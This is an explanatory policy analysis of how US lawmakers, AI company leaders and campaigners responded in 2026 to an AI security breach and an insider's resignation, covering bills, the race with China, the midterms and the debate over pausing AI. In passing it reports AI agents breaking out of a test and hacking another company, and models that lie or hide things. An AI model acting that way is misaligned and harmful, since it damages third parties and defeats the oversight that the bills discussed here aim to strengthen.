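| Donald Trump | Said he had no concerns about extinction; signed the accord | Limited action without stated belief |

Introducing a bill counts as a public stance because it changes nothing until Congress passes it.

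Cruz's response shows how a warning about one danger can lead to work on another. Coxon had warned about systems that their makers can't control. Cruz hoped to see progress on a bill about misuse, from the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, which addressed nuclear and biological threats that AI makes easier. It would have developers test their models with government experts, and these tests could also reveal dangers from loss of control. Cruz also shared posts suggesting that Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups, so he apparently took the danger seriously but distrusted Coxon.

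In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, since many of the AI companies are in his state. The events of September therefore probably changed how he ranked the danger more than whether he believed in it.

The top Democrat on one committee supported a new select committee on AI without being convinced by the warning. The lawmaker told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but wanted the select committee because it would spare their own staff from having to learn the subject. Support for the committee therefore does not necessarily mean that a lawmaker was persuaded.

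Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some colleagues in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but didn't want to cross Trump. A published list of names, like ControlAI's, wouldn't do much to help these officials speak up, because they would still work for him.

Trump's record doesn't fit easily with the first premise, that decision-makers won't act on a risk they don't take seriously. On 10 September he told a reporter that he had no concerns about extinction, and four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how his Commerce Department used export controls in June, before any of the events above, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release.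 The government cited national security for the restrictions on Anthropic, and it lifted both sets of restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

Forcing a company to withdraw a model is a much stronger step than signing a voluntary accord, so the administration was willing to interfere with frontier developers without accepting that AI might kill everyone. But the restrictions ended as soon as the two sides reached an understanding. A president who feared extinction would presumably have wanted something more permanent.

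In Congress the most immediate obstacle was time. When members returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before the election. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. Johnson gave floor time that week to a narrow bill on data centres.

Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control themselves. Under that procedure, a single objection stops a bill. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible".

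### The race with China

Johnson and Trump gave the same reason for holding back. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump said the country would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI". The full argument is that American rules would slow American developers, China would not slow down in return, and falling behind China would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying.

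Sanger and Volz call the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether that is right depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a country that leads alone in AI gains 10, one that falls behind gets 2, and each gets 6 if they stay level. If either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. (These figures are invented.)

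| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Your choice | Your result if the rival holds back | Your result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10% | Race | 9 | 5.4 |
| 50% | Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | Race | 5 | 3 |

At 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 5.4 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. At 50%, racing is still better if the rival races, but holding back is better if the rival holds back. The better response to a rival that holds back changes at 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly 6, the same as when both hold back.

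A leader who thinks the risk is high therefore has a strong reason to find out whether China would hold back and how to check, while one who thinks it is close to zero has little reason to ask. Trump's answer makes sense if he believes what he told the reporter, and campaigners are unlikely to change it unless they first change his view of the danger to the winner. The example is too simple in other ways, since it has only two countries and, in the example, a race between them is no riskier than one country racing alone.

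The argument also applies to some rules much more than others. A long approval process would delay developers, while a duty to report incidents would barely delay them. Better security might even help the United States stay ahead. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing American companies' finished models. If so, a law requiring the companies to protect them would slow China more than it slowed the United States.

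The administration hasn't always behaved as if losing the race would be a disaster. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. These decisions suggest that the administration weighs other things against the argument about China, though they don't refute it. Johnson has been more consistent, since he supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

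Talks with China are the obvious way out of a race that neither side wants. On 9 September the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for an urgent dialogue on guardrails and testing. Trump mentioned Xi's visit the next day, but he talked about the state dinner. On 25 September the US government announced a dialogue, which was at least a step towards what Van Hollen had called for, though a dialogue doesn't commit either country to hold back.

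Altman and Amodei's briefing to the Security Council had a similar limitation. The council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so any action would still depend on those two governments.

### The breach, the messenger, the message or the voters

At least four things could have prompted politicians to respond: the breach itself, the fact that insiders gave the warning, what they said, and pressure from voters. Sorting the responses by date helps narrow down the causes, because nothing that happened after a response could have caused it.

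| Period in 2026 | What politicians did |
|---|---|
| Before OpenAI disclosed the breach | Two House bills or drafts on AI, from April and June; Trump's order on voluntary testing; the temporary restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI |
| After the disclosure, before Coxon resigned (21 July to 7 September) | The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act; a bill on self-improving AI; private talks among House Democrats about a select committee |
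| After Coxon resigned, before Amodei's essay (8 to 11 September) | Dozens of calls for action; Hawley's investigation |
| After Amodei's essay, before the election (12 September to 2 November) | Trump's rejection of guardrails; a bill to ban superintelligence; the accord |
| After the election (from 3 November) | The SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act |

The message alone can't explain why so many politicians reacted in one week of September 2026, because they had heard it before. Company chiefs had endorsed a sentence about extinction in 2023, and Schiff had heard the same from constituents for years. Coxon was blunter than the 2023 statement and named a date, which may have helped.

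The breach is a more plausible cause of the rush of calls for action. Two House bills followed it within two days, though one of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released in June. But if the breach had been enough, the rush should have come in July. It came seven weeks later, straight after the resignation. The summer recess may explain some of that delay, but members could have posted on X in August as easily as they did in September, when most were still away from Washington.

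There is still a good case that the messenger mattered. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* (whose article the Hindustan Times carried) that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. Coxon also gave up equity to speak, which made his warning more believable, because someone who thought the danger was small would have had less reason to do so. But other insiders had made similar sacrifices in earlier years without such an effect. Coxon's warning probably worked as well as it did because the breach had already happened, and without him the breach might have stayed a cybersecurity story. Wiblin also credits the two together with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress. No period had an insider's resignation of this kind without a recent breach, so we can't tell from the dates how much either would have achieved alone.

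The events of 2026 are more informative about the second premise, agreement among experts. The company chiefs came closest to a joint message on 12 September, when Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. By then dozens of members had already called for action, so the chiefs' agreement can't explain those calls. Two days after the chiefs agreed, Trump publicly rejected new controls. There had been some agreement earlier, since Coxon's colleagues backed him and more than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Still, the biggest response of the year followed one man's resignation rather than a joint statement.

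The reasons politicians give are weaker evidence, since they choose ones that will appeal to others, but three sponsors of the same bill gave different reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, points to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Don Beyer, also a Democrat, cites both recent incidents and warnings from experts. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican, mentions neither and says companies should show they have "done their homework". All three could support the bill without agreeing on which event made it necessary or how likely a catastrophe is.

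On 16 September, a broad coalition of advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to respond strongly to the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. Their letter, published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), described the risks as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards set by the government. The Center for AI Safety's political arm signed, but so did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are not known for campaigning about extinction. The coalition's request was much more specific than the one in the 2023 statement.

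Written messages may have influenced the content of bills more than whether anyone introduced them. The clearest example is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, which was public by 1 September. It would help federal evaluators find out how much of their development work AI companies have handed over to AI. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*.

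Amodei's essay may have had a similar effect. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The next day Schiff called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and by December the draft SAFE AI Act would have put government evaluators there. Others may have suggested the idea to Schiff. But a request this specific can be traced in legislation, so its effect is easier to study than that of a sentence about priorities.

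### What the midterm voters meant

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and many people took the result as a verdict on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

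The 56% figure is hard to interpret because the question combined two subjects. Someone whose electricity bill had gone up and someone who feared extinction could both have said yes. The poll also let voters name more than one major factor. CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, in which the economy and the cost of living caused most of the damage to his party. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on AI and has no reason to understate its role, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

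The votes on data centres are even weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building data centres "in their community". Building them elsewhere would satisfy people who object to noise, water use or higher electricity prices, but it would not help people who fear superintelligence, because a model trained in the next state is just as dangerous.

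Suppose that 30% of voters fear an AI catastrophe, and that 80% of them oppose a local data centre, compared with 70% of everyone else (invented figures). Then 73% of all voters would oppose the data centre, but only 33% of those opponents would fear a catastrophe, barely more than the 30% among all voters. A legislator could therefore infer almost nothing about whether someone feared catastrophe from their vote on the data centre.

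Polls that ask directly about the speed or safety of AI are better evidence. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if that slows development. So a president who opposes binding rules disagrees with most of his own voters, but the polls don't show how many of them would change their vote over the issue, or whether they were thinking of extinction, jobs or their children's chatbots.

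Congress's first big step after the election matched what people had voted on. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. None of the bills on frontier models had come near a vote like that, even though the data-centre bill's sponsors introduced it only in September, after the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. It would be odd for the data-centre bill to go first if public pressure had been mainly about catastrophe, though senators may have found it easier to agree on.

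The election could still help people who worry about catastrophe. A legislator who sees the industry's money fail has less to fear from voting for a strict law. The failure was perhaps less impressive than it looked, since the Hindustan Times article says that industry groups had generally backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled one another out. Some winners also connected the two subjects. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause on AI development. He will argue for both positions in office, though his voters may have cared only about the data centres.

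### The bills on the table in December

According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills proposed by 4 December would have created a system for evaluating frontier models, run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower.

| Bill | Sponsors | Checks on models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
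| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations verify safety | No release without the government's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations verify safety, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | None; companies must be able to shut their systems down | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

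Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It is also the only one of the three bills in the Commerce Department group to deal directly with the pace of development. The federal centre that tests AI models could make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, the centre could forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take 18 months to apply, but the power to issue emergency halts would come almost at once. (Senator Mark Warner has given the same name, the SAFE AI Act, to a different proposal.)

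The MONITOR Act would work more like drug approval, because a company would need permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would largely turn the Trump administration's informal practice into law. The FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies. Its original version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in several areas. Trahan later rewrote it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with her, had not signed on to the changes.

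The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach.

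Of the other bills, the SAFE AI Act looks most likely to have helped, since evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. The MONITOR Act's ban on release without approval wouldn't by itself stop an accident with a model that was never released. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's internal use of a model, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a break-in at another company might not have qualified. So even if the breach moved Congress to act, the resulting bill could still fail to cover the next breach. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that a message leads to useful action.

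The companies that had warned of danger also wrote proposals, but these weren't always as strong as the warnings. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if people could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

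In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A legislator who had taken Amodei's September essay seriously could reasonably wonder whether the essay or the draft showed what Anthropic wanted. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining tougher proposals, including independent tests and government power to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He may have changed his mind, or the October draft may have been an opening offer. Either way, the insiders' warning had reached Congress well before the company settled on what to ask for.

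### The votes needed to pass them

Republicans control both chambers until 3 January, so none of these bills could become law in 2026 without their leaders' help. Lieu wanted his bill passed before then. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth most senior post, which will give him a say over the agenda in the new Congress. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a December speech and plans to reintroduce his superintelligence ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

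By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. A bill supported by every Democrat would therefore need four Republican senators. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, because Republicans such as Hawley and Kennedy have been among the leaders on AI.

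A presidential veto is much harder to overcome. An override would need the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, again with every Democrat in favour. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes at the present level of concern, and guesses that it would take another event at least as shocking as the breach and Coxon's resignation.

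Trump might not veto every bill. He has said he favours kill switches, so Lieu and Moran's bill has a better chance than most. He could also present the MONITOR Act as a version of what his administration already does. Limits on the pace of development would be harder for him to accept, since he has spent the autumn saying that the United States must win.

Congress can also work around a veto by attaching smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding the federal testing centre properly this way. But the new committee chairs were already quarrelling over who should handle AI, and some lobbied against a select committee that might take over part of their work.

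Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Wiblin wants it to ask company staff under oath what models they are training and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests. Their answers would give legislators better evidence than Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe.

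## The same warning with different requests

Legislators could learn from sworn testimony what AI companies are building, but not what to do about it. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares on a meeting Soares had arranged with one member of Congress after Jacob Coxon's resignation. About six members dropped in and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?"

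Decision-makers who ask what to do about the warning get different answers depending on whom they ask. Soares co-wrote a book against building superintelligence at all. Dario Amodei also warns of catastrophe, but he runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The four requests that matter most here are to slow down together, keep careful developers in front, ban superintelligence, and stop regardless of what others do.

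### Slow down together

Amodei wants companies to keep improving AI, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he became more worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents with the wrong goals could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that spending even one or two extra years on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

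His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Starting with the evaluators makes sense because a company has little reason to keep to a limit if it can't check whether its rivals are doing the same.

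Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. Amodei added a possible 60-to-90-day wait in his second essay before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

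Other company leaders, including those at Nvidia and Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. By 16 September, the Associated Press had covered the split in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. His example suggests that each company can decide for itself when to wait, which the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* doubted. Nvidia's position is different because it sells the chips that developers use to train larger models and would probably lose sales in a slowdown.

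### Keep the careful developers in front

Amodei calls for a slowdown but also argues for staying ahead. Common Dreams reports that he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. He also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models.

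Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself. In September its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, published a piece called "You can't do safety from second place" (cited in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

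Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks that Anthropic, by building ever more capable models, pushes rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, and argues that a company could set a good example from second place. That objection is strongest for practices that rivals can adopt easily, such as publishing test results. It is weaker if people in government and industry listen to Anthropic because it is at the frontier.

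### Ban superintelligence

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. While Sanders was still drafting the bill, Noahpinion reported that it would include 20-year prison sentences for people who work on superintelligence.

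Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. Casar became interested in the issue through Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which persuaded him that the risk of extinction was real.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a strict regulator could ban some systems that people already use. Several developers have been unable to rule out that their models help novices with biological weapons, and Paul Christiano thinks current training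 increasingly produces models that lie. ControlAI's British bill avoids this particular problem because its precursors are resources rather than abilities.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the worry about China, because an American law would bind only companies in the United States. To address that, the bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

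Some people who share the fear want milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had asked Trump and Xi Jinping for an enforceable deal to end the race. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Shapira that she would rather prevent that process than ban it, and build a "speed dial" instead of a pause button.

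### Stop, whatever the others do

The most demanding request is for companies to stop developing AI even if their rivals carry on, and for worried employees to resign. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026. He had enjoyed his work, but his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and criticises those who stay. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her organisation's goal is an international treaty to pause frontier AI. Until governments agree to one, she wants individuals to refuse to work at companies like Anthropic.

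At a protest in March 2026, the group StopTheRace made a request that fell in between, asking each AI company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world did the same. A company making this promise gives up nothing until all the others have made it, and the others can be assured that they wouldn't be stopping alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Scott Alexander called the request reasonable but thought it so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness. He wrote that Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment.

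### Alexander's case against unilateral stopping

In autumn 2026 Alexander argued against the most demanding request in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long reply, quotes his definition. It covers companies, employees and countries that take the alignment problem seriously:

- Companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them.
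- Employees should quit, whether they work on safety or on making AI more capable, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI even if they expect others, such as China, to race on.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Alexander recommended that readers write to their representatives, join a group that campaigns for a pause, and sign up for a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people commit to it. He also wrote some of "Plan A", a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasters behind "AI 2027". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan centers on a joint system of AI regulation with China, because the US government can't control the situation while the two countries are racing.

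In *Against SURA*, Alexander uses "Plan A" for any route through a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else. He thinks the best hope without a pause is that the people building AI understand the alignment problem and work hard on it. If they all resign, he expects the companies to carry on with people who care less. The table lists his main premises, as Mowshowitz summarises them, with Mowshowitz's replies.

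| Alexander's premise | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Many actions that make a pause more likely also make things worse if there is no pause | True in general, but often false of the particular actions in dispute |
| A pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes will have to come without one | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| Campaigning for unilateral stopping damages the chances of success without a pause | True if everyone obeyed; unclear if only a few more people do |
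| People should campaign for a pause while preparing to manage without one | True for the world as a whole, but not necessarily for each person or group |
| Unilateral stopping makes even a pause less likely | Probably false |
| Most effective altruists and members of the related "rationalist" community now favour SURA | False; even a weak version is a minority view |

The two men agree on more than the title of Alexander's post suggests. Both want a global pause, and both accept that the world needs a plan in case a pause doesn't happen. They disagree mainly about what happens if a few more people quit, or if a few more campaigners tell people to quit.

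Whether quitting reduces the risk probably depends on the job. If an engineer stops designing faster chips, alignment research loses nothing, and AI might progress slightly more slowly. But few people can tell whether a model is hiding something, and if one of them resigns, the company may release a model that person would have blocked. Alexander defines SURA as asking both to leave, which makes it easier to argue against than a request aimed only at the engineer.

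His argument also depends on the premise that resignations do little to bring about a pause, and the evidence on that is mixed. Coxon's resignation helped set off the rush of interest in Congress. But Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Noahpinion names three more people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with similar concerns, all with much less public effect. An employee thinking of leaving can't know whether their resignation will have as much effect as Coxon's. They may reasonably guess that it won't, although many less publicized resignations could have prepared the public for his.

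Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues for more pressure to stop in general. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, published on 10 November, makes three claims that bear on the dispute:

- Stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks the damage from overregulation is tiny by comparison, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI by accident.
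- If people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the opposite fear to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.
- Involving the public is not very dangerous. Some of her colleagues seem to think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" whose actions nobody can predict.

Her first claim is persuasive against people who worry about lost economic growth, but Alexander fears that slowing only the most careful companies could raise the chance of catastrophe. A rule can slow AI overall and still leave it under the control of less careful developers. Italy is at least one awkward precedent for her second claim. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the country closed its last reactors in 1990, and more than three decades later it had not reopened any. However, one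 country's refusal is much easier to sustain than a halt by every country that could profit from AI, and a long delay would still be better than extinction.

The third claim matters most to the argument between Alexander and Mowshowitz, because a campaign for a pause needs the public. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if this were its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations. If China also saw the race as too dangerous, a treaty would be far easier to reach.

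So far the public's concern is broad but not urgent. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to figures Mowshowitz reproduces. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after its importance to them had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

### The dispute in numbers

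A formula shows why people with the same goal can disagree about a campaign for unilateral stopping. Let p be the chance of a global pause, A the chance of a good outcome if there is one, and C the chance of a good outcome if there isn't. The total chance of a good outcome is p × A + (1 − p) × C.

Suppose that p is 10%, A is 90% and C is 50% (the figures here and in the table are invented). The total is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 54%. Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of a pause to 15%, but so many careful people leave the companies that C falls to 40%. The total is then 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.40, or 47.5%, so the campaign has done harm.

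Someone who thinks the world has little chance without a pause gets the opposite result. If C starts at 10% and falls by the same proportion, to 8%, the total rises from 18% to about 20%.

| Belief about the campaign | Change in p | Change in C | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps a pause but hurts a fairly hopeful alternative | 10% → 15% | 50% → 40% | 54% → 47.5% |
| It helps a pause and hurts a nearly hopeless alternative | 10% → 15% | 10% → 8% | 18% → 20% |
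| It helps a pause and does no other harm | 10% → 15% | 50% → 50% | 54% → 56% |
| It makes a pause less likely as well | 10% → 8% | 10% → 8% | 18% → 15% |

If the campaign always raises p from 10% to 15% and cuts C by a fifth, it breaks even when C starts at about 20%. People should support it if their starting estimate of C is lower than that and oppose it if their estimate is higher. Someone who starts with C at 50% could support a campaign that raised p by the same amount only if it lowered C by no more than about two percentage points. If C fell from 50% to 40%, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 28% to break even.

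Alexander is well above the break-even point. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that things go well. With the invented values for p and A, C would have to be about 73%. He also told Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, that a really good plan without a global pause would have at least a 90% chance of working. He assumed such a plan would cut the risk to somewhat less than half his usual 25%. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone, with a lead of perhaps six to twelve months over their rivals.

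They disagree about C because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Without a pause, the usual hope is that developers can keep current models safe with a series of practical fixes until those models are good enough to do alignment research themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that success would look like this and thinks it might be possible. But companies might carry out the plan badly, the fixes might not work on more capable systems, or people might solve alignment and still not know what to do with a superintelligence. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz calls the approach "probably suicidal" and is dismayed that some people put the chance of it killing everyone at only about 10%.

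He also rejects one of Alexander's reasons for optimism, that AI models inherit some human virtue because they learn by imitating people. He says this implies that models start out virtuous and later training corrupts them, a picture he considers highly misleading. Better evidence on this question would help settle the argument about resignations, since anyone who became convinced that current methods will fail would have less reason to keep careful people inside the companies.

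If Alexander is right that unilateral stopping makes even a pause less likely, C hardly matters, because the campaign lowers the total for optimists and pessimists alike, as in the last row of the table. Stopping might have this effect if companies that stopped lost their influence over governments, or if officials came to see everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. Mowshowitz expects stopping to make a pause more likely, and the response to Coxon supports his view, though we can't tell from one case what a long series of resignations would do.

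### What the formula leaves out

The formula has only two outcomes, a global pause or no pause. Amodei's request falls between them, because evaluators and a waiting period would slow companies down without stopping them. A partial slowdown could raise C by giving researchers more time, and raise p by showing governments that they can check what companies are doing.

It also leaves out timing. Mowshowitz accepts that racing uses up valuable time, and a pause that comes after someone has built a superintelligence is worthless. A company that stops alone might therefore do some good by delaying the frontier for a few months, even if nobody follows it. The benefit would depend on how close its rivals are.

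People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Someone who fears that a company or government will use AI to take permanent control would count some futures without extinction as failures. Habryka thinks a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence, so even a successful pause could carry dangers that a single figure for A does not capture.

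The most serious omission is moral. Mowshowitz argues that people who help build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop. Many people think some acts are wrong even when they lead to slightly better results, a view philosophers call deontological. On that view, an engineer who is told that quitting would lower humanity's chances from 54% to 53% may still have to quit, just as a guard shouldn't torture prisoners even if his replacement would be crueller.

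Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist and that people sometimes have to weigh harms against benefits, even here. But he thinks those who keep building should admit they are doing something wrong instead of pointing out that others would do it anyway. Alexander compares them to people who use frontier AI and so help pay for it. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling, because one person's subscription has a tiny effect compared with working to build the system.

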